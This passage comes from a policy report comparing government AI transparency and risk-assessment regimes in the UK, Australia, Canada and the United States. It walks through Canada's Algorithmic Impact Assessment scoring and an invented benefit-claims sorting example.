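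The UK government set a target of publishing records for departments' in-scope tools by the end of 2025, and the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that it met this target. But the target covered only tools that departments had identified by March 2025, and it excluded arm's-length bodies, which run many frontline services.

Outsiders can't easily judge whether the repository is complete. Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* found that the 136 records it analysed came from 73 bodies, none of which had published more than six. Six seems few for the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs much of the benefits system, but the department may have few tools that qualify. Australia's simpler duty is easier to check because every agency it covers must have a statement, so a missing one is noticeable.

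Neither country sets a penalty for failing to publish, but the UK can press public bodies to comply when they seek the central approval required for some technology spending. Under the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), a body whose request is rated high-risk must explain how it is meeting the standard. If it is not, it must give reasons, but the request does not fail automatically.

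It is also unclear how many people read the records. When the government consulted the public while designing the standard, people liked having the information available but did not expect to look it up themselves. They wanted specialists to be able to scrutinise it for them. That is a good argument for detailed records, but it is a problem for Australia's statements. These are written for the general public, yet many people would find them hard to read, and they give specialists little detail to examine. In March 2026 the Government Digital Service evaluated whether the records improve public understanding and trust, but its progress page does not give the results.

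There is no sign that Australia modelled its statements on the UK's ATRS, which the DTA's standard does not mention. Both governments ask whether the public interacts directly with the AI or is significantly affected by it, but any official designing such a policy would probably think of those questions. Estonia's government, by contrast, translated the ATRS and piloted it in partnership with the UK.

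### Automated decisions without AI

Australia's AI policy does not cover rules-based systems, so agencies need not mention them in their transparency statements. The Privacy Act's new disclosure duty will partly fill this gap from 10 December 2026, because it also covers ordinary software. Anyone who wants a full account of an agency's automation will then have to read both its transparency statement and its privacy policy, neither of which has to be as detailed as an ATRS record.

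Agencies have disclosed little about automated decisions so far. The information commissioner's office reviewed what 23 agencies publish under the Freedom of Information Act, which already requires them to release information about how they operate. Only 17% clearly disclosed that they use automated decision-making, according to a summary by RIMPA (2026), a professional body for records managers. Another 9% probably used it without saying so. The reviewers could not identify any use by the remaining 17 agencies (74%) from public information. Some of those agencies may not automate any decisions, but the public cannot tell which ones from what they publish.

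## Assessing risk before a system is used

Canada, Australia and the United States require agencies to assess their riskier systems before using them. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) has no such requirement because it covers only disclosure. Canada's method produces a score, while Australia's relies on officials' ratings of likelihood and harm. The United States applies one set of safeguards to every high-impact use.

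### How Canada scores a system

Departments fill in Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) online, about their own systems. The current version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning what the department does to manage the risk. The risk questions fall into six areas:

| Area | Examples of what the questions cover | Questions | Maximum points |
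|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Public scrutiny, disadvantaged clients, exposure to fraud | 10 | 22 |
| System | Who built it and who answers for it | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether staff can explain it, whether it keeps learning | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | The kind of decision, such as a benefit or a licence | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health and income, and how long they last | 20 | 52 |
| Data | Personal information, bias, security classification | 16 | 55 |
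| Total | | 65 | 169 |

The mitigation questions carry up to 77 points, 10 for consultation and 67 for measures on data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. The tool then works out the impact level as follows:

1. It adds up the risk points to get the raw impact score.
2. It adds up the mitigation points. If they come to at least 80% of the maximum, which takes 62 points, it deducts 15% from the raw score. Otherwise it deducts nothing.
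3. It expresses the result as a percentage of 169. Up to 25% is Level I (little or no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high) and anything above that is Level IV (very high).

The deduction is all or nothing, so a department with 61 mitigation points gets no deduction. With 62 points, any system with a raw score between 86 and 99 drops from Level III to Level II.

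Adding up points also lets harmless answers offset a serious one. A system with the maximum score for its decision and its impact, and no points in the other areas, would reach only 36%, which is Level II. In practice such a system would also collect points for things like personal data, but much of the score has nothing to do with the harm a decision can cause.

Canadian departments that don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department claims no credit, but for risk questions it makes a system look safer when the department knows less about it. The questionnaire partly corrects for this. In the version set out in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), a department that is unsure whether its training data represents its clients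 can say so but must explain why.

Canadian departments complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment twice, at the start of the design phase and before launch. Many questions change between the two. For example, departments first report whether they will test for bias, and later whether they have done so. A department can therefore earn points for planned measures in the first version but not in the final one, which it must publish in English and French on the government's open data portal. It must also update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's function or scope changes.

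### What each level requires

The directive's requirements depend on the impact level. The 2025 amendments followed the directive's fourth review. In the table, the peer review row is based on the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, which reflects the amended directive. The other rows are based on the proposed amendments in the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024).

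| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to clients | Plain-language notice in every service channel | As Level I | Notice also points to the published explanation | As Level III |
| Explanation | General account on a website | Also an individual explanation when the department refuses a benefit or service, or takes regulatory action | As Level II | As Level II |
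| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts and two independent reports |
| Final decision | System may decide; staff can override it | As Level I | A human | A human |
| Approval to operate | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

In Canada, an assistant deputy minister is the senior official in charge of the programme, and the deputy head runs the department. Level IV systems need approval from outside the department, from the Treasury Board, and Australia's policy has no equivalent requirement.

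Some duties apply at every level, including legal consultation, testing, monitoring and providing a way to challenge decisions. The proposed amendments would require this recourse to be "timely, effective, and easy to access". Departments would also have to record complaints and each time staff overrule the system, and act on what they find.

Most of the proposed changes were stricter than the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which required neither notice nor approval at Level I. But the proposal also removed a duty to release source code that the government owns, and the Secretariat proposed no other way for outsiders to inspect it.

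### The Australian assessment

When an Australian agency designs a new use of AI, it checks whether the use meets the policy's criteria for scope and records the answer. If the use is in scope, the agency must begin an impact assessment at the design stage, finish it before deployment and apply the safeguards it has agreed on. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* gives agencies until mid-December 2026, 12 months after the start of version 2.0, to begin these assessments. They have until 30 April 2027 to deal with existing uses.

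The DTA piloted a draft of the tool, then called an AI assurance framework, in 21 agencies in 2024. It published version 1.0 in December 2025. Agencies can use the tool as it stands or build all its provisions into their own process, as long as that process rates risks at least as severely. This means an agency that already has a risk process doesn't have to run a second one.

The tool has 12 sections, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025). The first two cover basic facts about the system and its purpose, including whether something other than AI would solve the problem. Officials then rate the risks and record whether the use crosses the threshold for closer assessment. The next seven sections follow Australia's AI Ethics Principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, transparency, contestability,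 human-centred values and accountability. The last section covers review and next steps.

The guidance's introduction names those principles as the basis of the tool, but does not credit Canada's AIA or the assessment framework that New South Wales has required its agencies to use since 2022. The Australian tool only loosely resembles Canada's, since it has no points or total score.

For each category of risk, officials instead judge how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, then look up the combination in a matrix. The result is the inherent risk, which the guidance defines as the risk with only existing or standard controls in place. Officials rate the residual risk after the agency adds new safeguards. Because they rate each category separately, a low privacy risk can't cancel out a high risk of discrimination. But two officials could easily disagree about whether a harm is "major",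 and the guidance notes that choosing ratings can be hard. It suggests consulting experts but doesn't require it.

For a medium inherent risk, the agency only has to consider giving a board or senior executive charge of the use. A high inherent risk brings four duties:

- The agency must tell its accountable official why the risk is high, what safeguards it proposes and what risk would remain.
- A designated board or senior executive must govern the use.
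- Once the agency has decided to deploy the system, it must notify the DTA through the accountable official.
- The agency must review the use at least every 12 months and report the results to the board or executive.

These duties depend on the inherent rating, so an agency can't avoid them by promising safeguards. Australia is stricter on this point than Canada, where enough mitigation can lower a system's level and therefore the department's obligations. An Australian agency still has some flexibility, because it can argue that a particular safeguard is one of its standard controls and that the inherent rating should reflect it.

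No one outside an agency has to approve a deployment. The agency tells the DTA about a high-risk use only after deciding to go ahead, and the DTA's accountability standard says the notice isn't meant to hold agencies back. The AI Plan for the Australian Public Service provides for an AI Review Committee to look at high-risk uses, which would add some outside scrutiny, but the policy gives no such body a veto.

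### The American minimum practices

The United States sorts AI uses into only two risk groups, high-impact and the rest. Under M-25-21, an agency must test a high-impact system in realistic conditions before deploying it, and complete an impact assessment covering its purpose, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review it. After launch, the agency must monitor the system, ensure a human can intervene and offer affected people a human review. It also has duties on training, feedback and appeals. Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place.

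The Chief AI Officer can waive a practice so that the agency does not have to stop a use of AI. To do so, the officer must determine in writing that the practice would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB and publish a summary of it. Australia's policy has neither a general duty to stop a use nor a published list of exceptions.

M-24-10 set out two categories of AI. Safety-impacting AI included systems that control dams or medical devices, and rights-impacting AI included systems that help decide who gets a job or a benefit. For rights-impacting AI, agencies also had to reduce discrimination, notify people whom the AI had harmed, and let people opt out in favour of a human where practicable. M-25-21 dropped the notice and the opt-out, and reduced the separate work on discrimination to the civil rights part of the impact assessment.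 An American may therefore have a right to appeal a decision but get no notice that AI played a part in it, which makes the appeal harder to use.

### An invented case: sorting benefit claims

Suppose an agency pays an allowance to people who care for disabled relatives. It trains a machine-learning model on five years of past claims. The model sends each new claim either to a fast queue, where an officer usually approves it within a week, or to a slow queue, where officers ask for more evidence and claims can take two months. An officer makes every final decision. The agency, the tool and the scores below are invented.

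In Canada, the tool is in scope because it supports an officer's decision. The department's answers score 12 points for the project, 8 for the system, 9 for the algorithm, 5 for the decision, 27 for impact and 34 for data. The raw score is 95 out of 169, or 56%. The department has 58 mitigation points, four short of the 62 it needs for the deduction, so the tool is at Level III. A human must make the final decision and the deputy head must approve the system.

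With four more mitigation points, the score would fall by 15% to 80.75, or 48%, and the tool would be at Level II. An assistant deputy minister could then approve it, and the directive would no longer require a human decision. The department would still need a new assessment before letting the model start approving claims.

In Australia the tool is also in scope, both because it uses personal data and because it materially influences decisions. Officials worry that the model will send too many claims from migrants to the slow queue, because officers questioned those claims more often in the past. They judge this "possible" and the harm "major", which they take to be a high inherent risk under the matrix. The agency then decides to check a random sample of the slow queue every week and to let no claim wait longer than 30 days. Officials now think the harm unlikely and rate the residual risk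 medium. Because the inherent risk was high, the agency still has to put a board or executive in charge, notify the DTA and review the tool every year. Had officials called the harm "moderate", the inherent rating might have been medium, in which case none of those duties would apply.

For a claimant, the two systems differ more than the ratings suggest:

| | Canada, Level III | Australia, high risk |
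|---|---|---|
| Told that software sorts claims | Yes, by a notice before the decision | The policy does not require it; the agency's privacy policy may disclose it from 10 December 2026 |
| Told why the agency refused the claim | Yes, including the main factors behind the model's output and how the officer used it | Ordinary reasons for the decision; the policy adds no duty to explain the model's part |
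| Told why the claim took two months | No individual explanation | No individual explanation |
| Able to read the assessment | Yes, on the open data portal, with the peer review or a summary of it | Not unless the agency publishes or releases it |
| Able to contest a refusal | Yes, and the department must say how | Yes, through internal review and then a tribunal, under other law |

In its guidance on contestability, the DTA asks agencies to consider how a person could challenge an automated decision. An agency that takes this seriously may tell claimants as much as a Canadian department would. But claimants can't see the agency's answers, so they would struggle to argue that the model had treated them unfairly.

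Neither country deals well with delay, the most likely harm from this tool. Canada gives people an individual explanation only when it refuses them. A carer who waits two months and then gets the allowance therefore gets no explanation and has nothing to appeal, even if the model put her in the slow queue by mistake.

The invented scores may also be too high. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* give a raw score of 30, at Level I, to a real machine-learning tool that helps manage the workload of Employment Insurance claims. Under the older rules that applied, the tool needed no peer review or notice to clients.

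In the United States, OMB presumes that AI used to adjudicate benefits is high-impact. An agency could try to rebut this presumption by arguing that officers decide each claim on the evidence and that the model's sorting is not a principal basis for their decisions.

### Criticism of the Canadian system

Canada's directive has been in force long enough to attract serious criticism, much of which would also apply to Australia's newer tool. The most basic complaint is that the department that wants the system answers the assessment questions itself, and as the invented case shows, a few points can change what it has to do. The department also picks its own peer reviewers and may pay them.

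Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's guide, reviewers must first check the department's answers in the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and confirm the impact level. If they find errors that call for a new assessment, they should not continue until the department has dealt with them. Reviewers should have at least five years' relevant experience and declare any conflicts of interest, which may include being paid. Peer review is a real check on a Level III system, but Level I systems get none, so a department that wrongly scores its system at Level I also avoids the reviewer who might have noticed the error.

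Publication helps because outsiders can read the answers and dispute them. But departments have published only a few dozen assessments, while the new federal register lists more than 400 AI systems. These figures overstate the gap because many systems on the register make no decisions about individuals, and the directive exempts systems that departments developed or bought before April 2020 unless they have changed them significantly. Still, departments in several important areas have used the AIA. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024) lists the employment and transport departments, Veterans Affairs and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police.

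Some assessments have also been released late, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists the timing of their release among the directive's challenges. The amendments proposed in 2024 would require a senior official to approve each assessment and publish it before the system is launched. The official would also send the Secretariat a summary of how the system meets the directive, which would make it harder for a department to launch a system without the Secretariat knowing.

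Another objection, from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, is that attempts to quantify AI risk bring problems of their own. The institute notes that the Treasury Board set the points for each question by judging its importance relative to the others. A score of 56% therefore depends on those judgements, even though it looks like a measurement. Australia's ratings also depend on judgement, and the public can't see how agencies reach them.

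AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) goes much further, proposing continuous monitoring, stronger human oversight and mandatory safety cases (documented arguments that a system is safe enough to operate). The group, which campaigns on AI governance, takes nuclear power and aviation as its models. The directive already requires scheduled monitoring, and a full safety case would be a heavy burden for a tool that sorts claims into two queues. It would make more sense for Level IV systems, for which the directive already calls for two independent reviews and the Treasury Board's approval.
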